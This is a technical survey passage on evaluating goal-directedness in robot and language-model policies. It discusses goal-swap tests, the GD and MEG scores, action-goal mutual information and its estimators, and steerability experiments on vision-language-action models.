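In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested robot policies on 50 simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. They counted an *intention* as correct if, at any point in the episode, the gripper came within a small radius of the object it was supposed to move. They also recorded whether the gripper grasped that object and whether the robot completed the task. The table gives percentages for π0 after fine-tuning on BridgeV2, a large collection of robot demonstrations.

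| Tasks | Intention | Grasp | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 |
| Original tasks | 99.0 | 77.8 | 47.6 |
| Unfamiliar destination object | 100 | 66.1 | 24.4 |
| Irrelevant objects added | 82.9 | 61.1 | 25.2 |
| Instruction needs common sense, irrelevant objects added | 38.9 | 17.2 | 10.6 |

With an unfamiliar destination, the arm always approached the right object but completed only a quarter of the tasks, so the failures came after it had chosen what to pick up. In the last row, it approached the right object in only 38.9% of episodes, so most failures began with the choice of object. The intention score covers only the object to be moved, so a robot that carried the right object to the wrong destination would still receive a full score.

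The 99.0% intention rate on the original tasks is also weak evidence that π0 used its instruction, because those scenes contain only the object to be moved and its destination.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter criterion, the place where the gripper first closes. It tested six VLAs on LIBERO-Object scenes in which the requested object had traded places with another. Five almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had stood in training, although a different object was now there. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where another task's target had stood in training, so π0.5 could have reached it by repeating a learned movement. Excluding those cases leaves 29 of the 42 episodes.

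When Zhang and colleagues instead kept the scene the same and requested a different object in it, three VLAs went to the location of the scene's original task, while π0, a variant called π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. The π policies responded to the new instruction but did not go to the object it named. An experimenter who counted any movement toward the object's usual place would wrongly score these episodes as attempts at the new goal. Someone who recorded only "new object", "old object" or "neither" would label them "neither" and might blame clumsiness. The attempt score must therefore use the object's current position, and it helps to record where the arm went when it missed.

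### Competence on each goal

A policy that never attempts the new goal might be unable to reach it, for example because it cannot recognize the object. Experimenters can make this explanation less likely by choosing goals that the policy has encountered before. Jiang and colleagues used alternative objects that were visible, reachable and, in LIBERO-Object, present in the training set. There π0.5 attempted the new target in 13.0% of trials and completed the task in 11.5%, so poor execution explains very little of its low success rate.

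A better check is to remove whatever competes with the new goal. In LIBERO-CF, removing the trained object doubled average success under the same instructions, so at least some of the earlier failures were not due to inability. The check should use the same layout as the swap, because a policy that can pick up an object in one place may not be able to do so in another.

In an unfamiliar room, the familiar-only follower turns left at the fork whatever its stated goal, so changing the goal can't show whether it is able to turn right there. That requires a separate test. The experimenter could block the left branch. If the policy then takes the right branch, it was already able to turn right, and its failures with the goal "right" were failures to follow the goal.

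### What measured abilities would allow

Many tasks require several skills at once, and a policy may have each of them only in part. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimate how well a language model would do if it fully used the skills it has, then compare this with how well it does. Their score is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random),

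where R_actual is the model's average return on the task, R_random is the return from random choices, and R_able is the best return that its measured abilities permit. A score of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, even if it did the task imperfectly. A score of 0 means that it did no better than chance, and a negative score means that it did worse.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Each block's height is between 5 and 10 cm, and the model can measure any block as often as it likes, with random errors of about 10%. The procedure has four steps:

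1. Ask the model, as a separate task, to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors.
2. Simulate the tower task by adding errors from that record to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that then appear tallest. The average true height of these towers is R_able.
3. Simulate choosing two blocks at random to obtain R_random.
4. Run the model on the tower task itself to obtain R_actual.

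Two blocks picked at random from five have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm combined. Suppose a model's measuring errors would limit it to an average of 17.3 cm, but its towers average 16.8 cm. Its score is (16.8 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or about 0.78. The 0.5 cm between 16.8 and 17.3 cm is a failure to use an ability the model showed elsewhere, and the 0.2 cm between 17.3 and 17.5 cm is a limit on that ability.

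Everitt and colleagues also had models divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version the model only stated its answer, and in another it had to build the towers while 20% of its actions were replaced at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. A final version also required it to measure the blocks first. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks (three, four and five), and ran 10,000 simulations per setting.

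Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1, and their shortfalls on the measuring tasks were small enough to be due to chance. The tested models are now several generations old, so the results are more useful for demonstrating the method than for judging current systems.

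A model's score depended on more than its task performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a requested arrangement in isolation but no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement, and this gap lowered its score. A longer context could have caused such drops, so the experimenters led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did not.

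The method assumes that a model shows its full ability on the subtasks. If it makes little effort on them too, R_able will be too low and the score too high. The model must also understand how the subtasks fit together. For three of the four tasks, the experimenters had to add a hint that the first arrangement considered might not be the best. Training to give short answers could also compete with the stated goal, so a low score does not show why the model departed from it.

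A high score also does not show that a model follows its stated goal. A model that built the tallest tower whatever the prompt requested would score 1 on the tower task. Measuring ability can rule out inability as the reason a model fails when the goal is swapped, but the experimenter still has to swap the goal to test whether the model's behavior depends on it.

### Keeping the difficulty constant

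If measuring ability is impractical, an experimenter can change the task in ways that should not make it harder. Arghal, Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The model received a complete text map of a grid and moved one square at a time toward a marked goal. The experimenters generated ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each grid.

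The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids, and from 100% on grids without internal walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes. The goal was equally explicit throughout, so this pattern suggests limited ability more than failure to follow the goal. Some wrong moves would also have been correct on the inaccurate map that probes recovered from the model's activations.

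Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest path. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no statistically significant difference in any measure of performance, so the agent evidently did not do much better overall on one version of the task than on the other. But the test could miss a directional habit. If the original goals lay to the left as often as to the right, an agent that favored moving right would do better on some reflected grids and worse on others, and the average would hardly change. A better test for such habits would compare the size of the differences within pairs, regardless of sign, with the variation between repeated runs.

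Another experiment added a key to the map. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its moves that were not on a shortest path, 75% went toward the key. Inability does not explain these detours well, because the agent handled the longer task with the door almost perfectly. The experimenters conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work even when the map had no door.

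Another grid had two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The agent took the key in 67.3% of runs. Choosing that route was compatible with pursuing the goal because it added no steps, so this figure should be compared with how often the agent took the same route when the key was absent. The agent's success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference well within chance for 100 runs of each. The 17% of runs with an unnecessary pickup are therefore clearer evidence that something other than the stated goal influenced the agent.

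### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Another approach is to measure how well we can predict an agent's behavior by assuming that it pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The score draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior.

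The calculation starts with a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every average utility that some policy could attain, it finds the policy that attains it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. "Randomly" here means with the highest entropy, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the agent beyond its level of success. For a single decision, these maximum-entropy policies have the form

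π_β(a|s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | a, s]).

The number β sets how strongly the policy favors actions with high expected utility. At β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it approaches the best action every time. When β is negative, it favors the worst actions. MEG takes the β that best predicts the agent's actual choices and compares the prediction with a uniform guess among the |A| available actions:

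MEG = max_β E[log π_β(a|s) − log(1/|A|)].

For a sequence of decisions, the score adds up the terms, and the calculation of π_β also includes later utility. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes toward it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess, so the score is 0.19 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69 nats, which is one bit.

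At the fork, let U be 1 for reaching the stated side and 0 otherwise. An agent that succeeds with probability p then has a score in bits of

MEG = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The lamp-follower succeeds in 95% of training episodes, so its score is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. If the experimenter draws goals independently of the lamp, the lamp-follower's success rate is 50% and its score is 0. The score changes even though the policy is the same, because MEG measures how well the stated goal predicts the policy's behavior, whatever the cause.

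The table compares MEG with the ability-based score, GD. It assumes that every policy is able to walk to either side.

| Policy and test | Success (%) | MEG (bits) | Signed MEG (bits) | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 100 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Lamp-follower, training episodes | 95 | 0.71 | +0.71 | 0.9 |
| Lamp-follower, goals independent of lamp | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite policy | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
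| Familiar-only follower, unfamiliar rooms | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The opposite policy gets the same MEG as the follower. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the unique best and unique worst policies for U both reach the maximum score, because a very negative β predicts the worst one perfectly. They note that multiplying the score by the sign of the difference between the agent's utility and a random policy's would make it negative for policies that do worse than random. The fourth column applies this correction, which MEG needs when it is used to test for goal tracking.

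MEG allows for imperfect agents, but it only partly separates inability from failure to follow the goal. Suppose a slippery floor reverses the agent's turn in 20% of episodes. The follower then succeeds only 80% of the time but still scores 1 bit, because MEG predicts its choices, which are all correct. If the follower instead misread its goal in 20% of episodes, it would also succeed 80% of the time but score 0.28 bits. Wrong choices lower the score whether they come from confusion or indifference, but failures caused by the environment don't. If no available action affects U, the score is 0 for every policy.

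Scores for different goals are also hard to compare. In a small grid with a cliff, the score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8 as the target area grew from one square to three, and was 18.9 with four. When many policies can do well on a goal, success is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. A lower score after a goal swap may therefore mean only that the new goal is easier.

For a goal-conditioned policy, U must depend on the stated goal as well as the outcome. If U depended only on which side the agent reached, the follower would score 0, because it goes left and right equally often. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction among the variables that utility may depend on.

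### Can behavior identify a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because the same behavior fits many goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. Adding a condition to a goal produces a new goal, and both may prescribe the same behavior in every situation observed so far. In a grid with no cheese, random wandering is indistinguishable from searching for cheese. They conclude that goal-directedness scores measure the fit between a system and the model an observer has chosen for it, not a property of the system alone.

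The two sides agree on part of this. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as evidence that depends on the chosen variables, and they accept that a low score does not prove that an agent lacks goals. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that measuring ability separately could in theory deal with cases where an agent cannot affect the outcome. They also do not object to using such measures as practical tools if researchers make the assumptions clear.

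The objection has less force against tests of a stated goal, because the experimenter does not have to search all possible goals for the one that best fits the agent. The input supplies a candidate goal g, the success test f_g defines what satisfies it, and both are fixed before the agent acts. An experimenter can test whether a robot reaches for the mustard when the instruction changes from "tape" to "mustard" without deciding whether the mouse wants cheese in general. Some vagueness remains in f_g, such as whether touching the bottle is enough, but the experimenter can settle this in advance and report it.

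Even when the candidate goal is fixed, another goal may explain the behavior equally well or better. The lamp-follower scores 0.71 bits on training episodes if U rewards the stated side and 1 bit if U rewards the lit side, so the lit side is the better explanation. The difference comes entirely from the 5% of episodes in which the two sides differ. In a sample with no such episodes, both explanations score 1 bit. Similarly, going to the requested object and going to where that object stood in training are the same behavior until someone moves the object, as Zhang and colleagues did.

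According to Arghal and colleagues, behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent is optimal, observes everything and generalizes perfectly, and if the experimenter can design its environments. They doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions. Testing a stated goal against a specific alternative requires only a situation in which the two goals call for different actions and the agent can take either.

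## Mutual information between goal and action

A goal swap compares a policy's behavior under two goals, while mutual information summarizes the effect of a whole set of goals in one number. An experimenter can often calculate mutual information from the policy's action probabilities without running episodes to the end. It measures how sensitive the policy is to the goal, so a high value does not show that the policy pursues its goals. The value also depends on which goals the experimenter draws and how often.

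### Entropy and information

The entropy of an action A is the uncertainty about which action the policy will take, in bits:

H(A) = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a).

It is 0 when the action is certain, 1 bit for an even choice between two actions, and log₂ k for k equally likely actions. Learning the goal G usually reduces this uncertainty, and the average reduction is the mutual information between action and goal:

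I(A;G) = H(A) − H(A|G).

Here H(A|G) is the entropy of the action under each goal, averaged over the goals. *A space of goals* (2021) gives an equivalent definition of mutual information as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the joint distribution of two variables to the product of their separate distributions. The KL divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is Σ p log₂(p/q), which is never negative and is zero only if p and q are identical. Mutual information is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. It is also symmetric, so the goal gives as much information about the action as the action gives about the goal.

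A policy sees the state as well, and the state may predict both the goal and the action. *Action-goal information* therefore measures how much the goal tells about the action once the state is known:

I(A;G|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,G).

It is an average over states, and it equals

I(A;G|S) = E[KL(π(a|s,g) ‖ p(a|s))], where p(a|s) = Σ_g p(g|s) π(a|s,g).

The mixture p(a|s) describes how the agent acts in a state when we don't know its goal. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) calls it the agent's "habit". The mutual information is the average distance by which the goal moves the agent away from this habit. The paper adds this quantity to the agent's training objective, with a positive sign to make its actions reveal the goal to a partner or a negative sign to hide the goal from an opponent. *LangForce* uses a related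 term to strengthen the effect of the instruction on a VLA.

### The fork in bits

At the fork, the state is which lamp is lit. In the training episodes, left and right are equally common, so H(A) is 1 bit for both the follower and the lamp-follower. The goal determines the follower's action completely, so H(A|G) is 0 and I(A;G) is 1 bit. The lamp-follower goes to the stated side 95% of the time, so some uncertainty remains once we know the goal:

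H(A|G) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits.

The policy never uses the goal, but its I(A;G) is 0.71 bits, entirely because the lamp predicts the goal and determines the action.

Conditioning on the lamp removes this error. Once we know which lamp is lit, the lamp-follower's action is certain and the goal adds no information about it, so I(A;G|S) is 0. But the goal-follower's score also drops, to 0.29 bits, because the lamp alone predicts its action 95% of the time. If the experimenter draws goals independently of the lamp, the goal-follower's score returns to 1 bit because the lamp no longer predicts its action.

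| Policy | Training episodes, lamp ignored | Training episodes, given the lamp | Independent goals, given the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Lamp-follower | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite policy | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Familiar-only follower, unfamiliar room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The opposite policy scores the same as the follower in every column. Its action reveals the goal just as reliably, since an observer who sees it turn left knows the goal was "right". No goal distribution can give the two policies different scores, because mutual information does not change when we relabel the actions.

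### Which goals to draw

The follower's 0.29 bits and 1 bit are both correct. The 0.29 bits, measured with goals from the training distribution, is how much the stated goal adds in typical episodes to what can already be inferred from the scene. Choosing goals independently of the scene gives 1 bit, which measures how much the policy would respond if any of the goals could occur in any scene. Testing whether a policy depends on its goal usually requires independent goals, restricted to those the agent could achieve.

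The score also depends on which goals are tested. Suppose a policy can tell whether an object is in the left or right half of a table but cannot tell objects in the same half apart. With two equally likely goals, it scores 0 bits if both are in the same half and 1 bit if they are in different halves. With ten equally likely goals, five in each half, it still scores 1 bit out of a possible 3.32. A value in bits is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter reports the goals and their frequencies.

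A small change in the formula can unintentionally change the goal distribution. Strouse and colleagues calculate the agent's habit by weighting each goal by its overall frequency, but the definition requires its frequency in the given state. If we did this for the training episodes at the fork, the habit would be an even split between left and right, and the follower would score 1 bit instead of 0.29. The extra 0.71 bits is the KL divergence of the actual habit given the lamp (95% to 5%) from the assumed even split.

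Even if the goal is independent of the starting state, later states depend on it. Once the follower has entered the left branch, its position shows that its goal was "left", so action-goal information calculated from recorded episodes is 0 there. The recordings don't show whether the follower would turn back if its goal changed. To find out, the experimenter has to present other goals in the same state.

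Relabeling creates another distribution, in which the goal is a state that the agent later reached. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) prove in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that, under standard assumptions, a more distant relabeled goal contains no more information about the current action than a nearer one on the same path. This is because the action affects the distant state only through the nearer one. The information strictly decreases when paths that began with different actions later merge.

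In one of their examples, a robot must place three cubes, which it can do in six orders. If all six are equally likely, the choice of the first cube, A, has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the relabeled goal is the scene after one placement, it identifies the first cube and provides all 1.58 bits. After two placements, either of the placed cubes could have been first, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the goal provides 0.58 bits. After three placements, the goal provides no information about A.

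These figures describe a dataset, not a trained policy, but the dataset influences what a policy learns. Zhou and colleagues trained policies on goals at various distances and then tested them with nearby subgoals from a planner that knew the best route. Imitation policies trained on more distant goals were much worse at reaching the nearby ones. Policies trained with reinforcement learning were less affected. This fits their analysis, because a learned estimate of each action's value is a second source of information about the goal.

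Mixing in unrelated states as goals during training reduced performance for every algorithm tested. The advice to draw goals independently still applies when testing a trained policy, because the policy chooses its action in light of the random goal it is given. A training procedure instead attaches the random goal to an action recorded earlier, which the goal could not have affected, so the network learns from the pair that goals are uninformative.

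### When the scene fixes the goal

Because mutual information is symmetric, we can also write it in terms of uncertainty about the goal:

I(A;G|S) = H(G|S) − H(G|S,A).

Entropy over a discrete set of goals is never negative, so

I(A;G|S) ≤ H(G|S).

The mutual information between goal and action given the scene cannot exceed H(G|S), the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the scene is known. If each scene occurs with only one goal, H(G|S) is 0 and every policy scores 0, whether it follows every instruction or ignores language. This would happen on LIBERO-Object with its original pairs of scene and instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, the limit is 3.32 bits at the start of an episode.

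The bound also limits how much a network can reduce its training loss by using the instruction. *APT* (2026) derives this for VLAs. The lowest achievable loss is H(A|S,G) for a policy that uses images and the instruction, and H(A|S) for one that uses images alone. These losses differ by I(A;G|S), so if H(G|S) is at most ε, ignoring the instruction raises the lowest achievable loss by at most ε. For demonstrations by the follower at the fork, a policy that learns the goal can reach a loss of 0, while one that uses only the lamp can reach 0.29 bits by going to the lit side with probability 0.95. *APT* argues that gradient descent will tend toward the policy without language because it is simpler, at least when the part of the network that produces actions starts from random weights.

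The bound limits how strongly actions and instructions can depend on each other within the dataset, but not what the trained network does with a new pair. Zero information in the data only removes the training incentive to use the instruction. *LangForce* calls the loss of information in such datasets "information collapse" and concludes that it prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already captures. That conclusion does not follow from the bound, and Xie and Alanwar's colored squares are a counterexample. They reduced H(G|S) to 0 in training, yet the policy still usually carried out the instruction when a square contradicted it.

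### Two goals and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

With two equally likely goals, action-goal information reduces to a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Write π₁ and π₂ for the action distributions under the two goals in a given state. The habit is their average, m = (π₁ + π₂)/2, and the KL form of the definition becomes

I(A;G|S=s) = ½ KL(π₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(π₂ ‖ m).

The right-hand side is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between π₁ and π₂. It is 0 if the goal makes no difference and 1 bit if the two distributions never produce the same action.

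For example, suppose an agent turns left 80% of the time when the goal is "left" and 40% of the time when the goal is "right". On average it turns left 60% of the time, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The entropies under the two goals are 0.72 and 0.97 bits, which average 0.85, so the mutual information is 0.12 bits. The goal changes the probability of turning left by 40 percentage points, but the score is only an eighth of its maximum. Exchanging π₁ and π₂ doesn't change the score, which also shows why the opposite policy scores the same as the follower.

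### Estimating the information

When a policy chooses from a short list of actions and outputs their probabilities, an experimenter can calculate the mutual information in a given state exactly. They run the network once for each goal, average the outputs to get the habit, and calculate the entropies. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a 4 × 4 grid with two movable cubes and six actions so that every case can be enumerated and such quantities calculated exactly. In larger environments, the only error comes from testing a sample of the states rather than all of them.

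Enumerating every possible action becomes impossible for robots. A vision-language-action model may output ten steps of seven numbers each, and dividing each number into just ten ranges gives 10⁷⁰ possible actions. Many policies also generate actions by gradually refining random noise, without providing their probabilities, so the experimenter can only draw samples.

Estimating mutual information from a finite sample tends to make a policy look more dependent on its goal than it is. Suppose a policy flips a fair coin and ignores the goal, and the experimenter draws one action for each of two goals. The estimate from counts is 1 bit if the actions differ and 0 if they match. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits, although the true value is 0. More samples reduce this bias, and shuffling the goal labels and repeating the calculation shows how much remains.

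With continuous actions, counting fails altogether because no two samples are identical. Kernel density estimation replaces each sample with a small bell curve and adds the curves together to approximate the distribution. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, use it to estimate how much an instruction tells about a VLA's next movements:

1. In a given state, draw 32 action sequences from the policy under each instruction.
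2. Estimate the density for each instruction separately and calculate its entropy.
3. Pool the samples from all instructions, estimate one density and calculate its entropy.
4. Subtract the average entropy within instructions from the pooled entropy.

The estimate depends on the width of the curves. Very wide curves blur all the instructions together, so the estimate approaches 0. Very narrow curves separate each sample from the others. If the density at each sample includes the curve centered on that sample, as in Chen and colleagues' formula, the estimate then approaches log₂ of the number of instructions, whatever the policy does. With ten instructions, a policy that ignores language could score anywhere from 0 to 3.32 bits.

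This problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows, because 32 samples are very sparse in a 70-dimensional space. Chen and colleagues therefore reduced each sequence to the difference between its final action and the robot's current state, which gave more stable estimates. This summary can only lose information about the goal. If two instructions lead the arm to the same place by different paths, the summary treats them as the same action. In their appendix, they also weight each sample's log density by the density itself. This counts the density twice, because samples already occur more often where it is high. The resulting scores may still rank states usefully, but they do not measure information in bits.

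Another approach is to train a second network to guess the goal from the state and action. If q(g|s,a) is the probability it assigns to each goal, then

I(A;G|S) ≥ H(G|S) + E[log₂ q(g|s,a)].

The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the network's guesses, so better guesses tighten the bound. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound of this form, with a code for the style of behavior in place of the goal. If there are ten equally likely instructions, which have an entropy of 3.32 bits, and the network's average loss on new cases is 2.3 bits, then the mutual information is at least 3.32 − 2.3, or about 1 bit. If the network guesses badly, the bound may be 0 or negative even for a policy that follows every instruction, so a low result may come from a weak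 network rather than a policy that ignores its goal.

InfoNCE, a popular alternative, trains a network to pick the goal that went with an action from a batch of candidates. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) notes that its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size. A batch of eight therefore allows at most 3 bits, less than the 3.3 bits needed for a policy that perfectly distinguishes ten equally likely instructions. Other estimators avoid this ceiling but vary widely from run to run. In *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, Song and Ermon (2019) prove that under some conditions the variance of one such family can grow exponentially with the true information. They also found that existing estimators violate basic properties of mutual information, such as the fact that processing data cannot add information. These problems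 are worst when the information is large, so they matter more for goals given as images or coordinates than for a short list of instructions.

Two estimators can give very different results on the same robot data. In *PoLAR*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the mutual information between 70-number action sequences and compact codes that describe the change between two camera images. These codes are not goals, but the estimation problem is similar. Across seven ways of producing the codes, estimates ranged from 2.7 to 8.6 bits with a method based on predicting the actions, and from −1.7 to 1.0 bits with InfoNCE, although true mutual information is never negative. The same codes ranked first and last under both methods, but those ranked second by prediction ranked sixth by InfoNCE. The prediction method compares its network with a simple bell-shaped model of the actions, which may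 fit them poorly, so its estimates can be too high as well as too low.

### Changing the instruction in mid-task

Chen and colleagues also measured steerability, which their information estimates were meant to predict. They call a policy *steerable* if it can switch tasks when the instruction changes partway through. They started each LIBERO-Goal task, changed the instruction at various points during the first 100 time steps, and recorded whether the robot completed the new task. The steerability score is the average success rate. With ten trials for each combination of state and new instruction, a full evaluation takes about 18,000 episodes.

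OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.252, π0.5 scored 0.403, and MolmoACT, a VLA designed to reason about space, scored 0.295. All three succeed on over 90% of ordinary LIBERO-Goal episodes, so they must use the instruction at the start. But they often fail to respond when the instruction changes during an episode, and the changes that worked were mainly early ones. This may be because the images reveal the task once the robot has begun to move things, which a probe of the visual features also indicated.

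The robot may have failed some of these tasks because it was unable to do them. Chen and colleagues assume that each policy can complete a task from the states in that task's own demonstrations. But a robot told to "open the drawer" while holding a wine bottle is in a state that the drawer demonstrations probably never included. It would count as a failure whether it carried on with the old task or tried to open the drawer with a full gripper. Recording the default rate, which is how often the robot completes the old task, would help to distinguish these two cases.

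On a physical robot, π0.5 fine-tuned on ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 90% of single tasks but only 33% of task switches. Adding demonstrations in which the robot changes task midway raised its success on switches to 73%. These demonstrations pair the same state with different instructions and different actions, which raises H(G|S) and allows the data to contain mutual information between action and goal.

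Running 18,000 episodes is expensive, so Chen and colleagues proposed the information estimate as a substitute. They argue that action-goal information is *necessary* for steerability:

1. Suppose that the policy can switch between two tasks, in both directions, from a given state.
2. Assume that its action distributions under the two instructions then differ by at least ε in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of actions.
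3. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates total variation to KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at least ε²/2 in natural-log units.
4. For two equally likely instructions, this divergence is the action-goal information. A state with less than ε²/2 therefore cannot be steerable.

With ε = 0.4, the threshold is 0.08 nats, or 0.12 bits. The argument is valid, but the assumption in step 2 is false in some states. While two tasks share a movement, a policy can have low action-goal information and still be easy to steer. In the corridor before the fork, for example, the follower's action-goal information is 0, but it will reach whichever side the experimenter names. In Chen and colleagues' own data, tasks with similar movements, such as putting a bowl on a plate and putting it on a stove, were among the easiest to switch between.

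Across different models and training methods, the correlation between estimated information and steerability was 0.74, so information accounted for a little over half of the variance in steerability. Among variants of π0.5, the correlation exceeded 0.9. These results support using the estimate to compare versions of one policy, but they are weaker evidence for using it to compare individual states. Chen and colleagues mainly use it for the latter, to collect more demonstrations in low-information states. In a direct test on the physical robot, training on 50 demonstrations chosen this way gave 80% success on one switch, compared with 75% for 50 chosen at random.

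High information does not guarantee steerability either. Different instructions may send the robot toward different but wrong movements, so the action depends strongly on language without serving the task. An instruction may also make the policy confident in a single wrong action. The opposite policy does both. One proposal is to divide the information by H(A|S), which gives the fraction of the uncertainty that the instruction removes and reduces the influence of states where actions vary widely for other reasons. This fraction still doesn't show whether the instruction moves the action toward the goal or away from it, since the opposite policy also scores 1. It is also unreliable for continuous actions, because the entropy of a continuous variable changes with its units and can be zero or negative.

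A single action may also be a poor guide to what happens over an episode. Longhini and colleagues point out that a robot arm with spare joints can move its hand along nearly the same path in several ways, so a large difference between actions may have no visible result. Small differences between actions can also add up to a large difference in outcome. If an agent on a line steps toward its goal 60% of the time and away from it otherwise, with goals equally likely on either side, each action carries only 0.03 bits of information about the goal. After 100 steps, however, the agent is on the goal's side of its starting point in about 97% of episodes.

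### When the goal should make no difference

Low mutual information between action and goal is a fault only if the goals call for different actions. Zhou and colleagues note that changing a cube's target location should not affect what a robot does before it has grasped the cube. An average over a whole episode combines steps where the goal should affect the action with steps where it shouldn't. If the follower takes nine steps along the corridor and then turns, its average is 0.1 bits per step. A longer corridor would lower that average even if the agent followed its goal just as well.

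To find out how much the goal *should* matter, we can calculate the same quantity for an expert policy π*, whose action is A*. I(A*;G|S=s) is 0 in the corridor and, with independent goals, 1 bit at the fork. A policy that scores 0 therefore matches the expert's score in the corridor but not at the fork.

Matching the amount is still not enough, because the opposite policy also has 1 bit at the fork. The experimenter needs to compare the actions themselves. Hyeon and colleagues prove a result that connects this comparison to action-goal information. Let Z be whatever the policy receives about the goal, such as a compressed version of it. The average KL divergence from the expert to the policy then splits into two parts:

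E[KL(π*(a|s,g) ‖ π(a|s,z))] = E[KL(π*(a|s,z) ‖ π(a|s,z))] + I(A*;G|S,Z).

Here π*(a|s,z) is the expert's behavior averaged over all the goals that the policy cannot distinguish. Better training can reduce the first part to zero, but it cannot remove the second, which comes from the information about the goal that Z leaves out. If Z contains nothing about the goal, the second part is I(A*;G|S), so the loss of any goal-blind policy is at least the expert's action-goal information.

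The table applies this to the fork with independent goals. A policy that never takes the expert's action has an infinite KL divergence, so each of the three deterministic policies here makes its usual choice 99% of the time and the other choice 1%.

| Policy | Action-goal information (bits) | KL divergence from the expert (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp-follower | 0 | 3.33 |
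| Opposite policy | 0.92 | 6.64 |

Comparing a policy with the expert distinguishes the follower from the opposite policy, which the mutual information between action and goal cannot do. It also distinguishes the lamp-follower from the coin flip, although both succeed half the time, because the lamp-follower assigns high probability to the wrong action whenever the lamp and the goal conflict. A divergence above 1 bit means the policy predicts the expert's actions worse than the best goal-blind policy.

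The second part of the formula can also show that a policy lacked the information it needed. In one of Hyeon and colleagues' examples, an agent on a line receives only its distance from the goal. It cannot tell a goal one step to the left from one that is one step to the right, so it cannot choose the correct action, however well it is trained. In their grid, the success rate depended much more on whether the representation preserved the expert's choice of action than on whether it preserved the state's value, which here reflects distance to the goal. Representations that kept only the direction of the goal tended to succeed. On a simulated task with three cubes, replacing a representation trained to predict value with one trained to predict actions raised the success rate from 16% to 41%.

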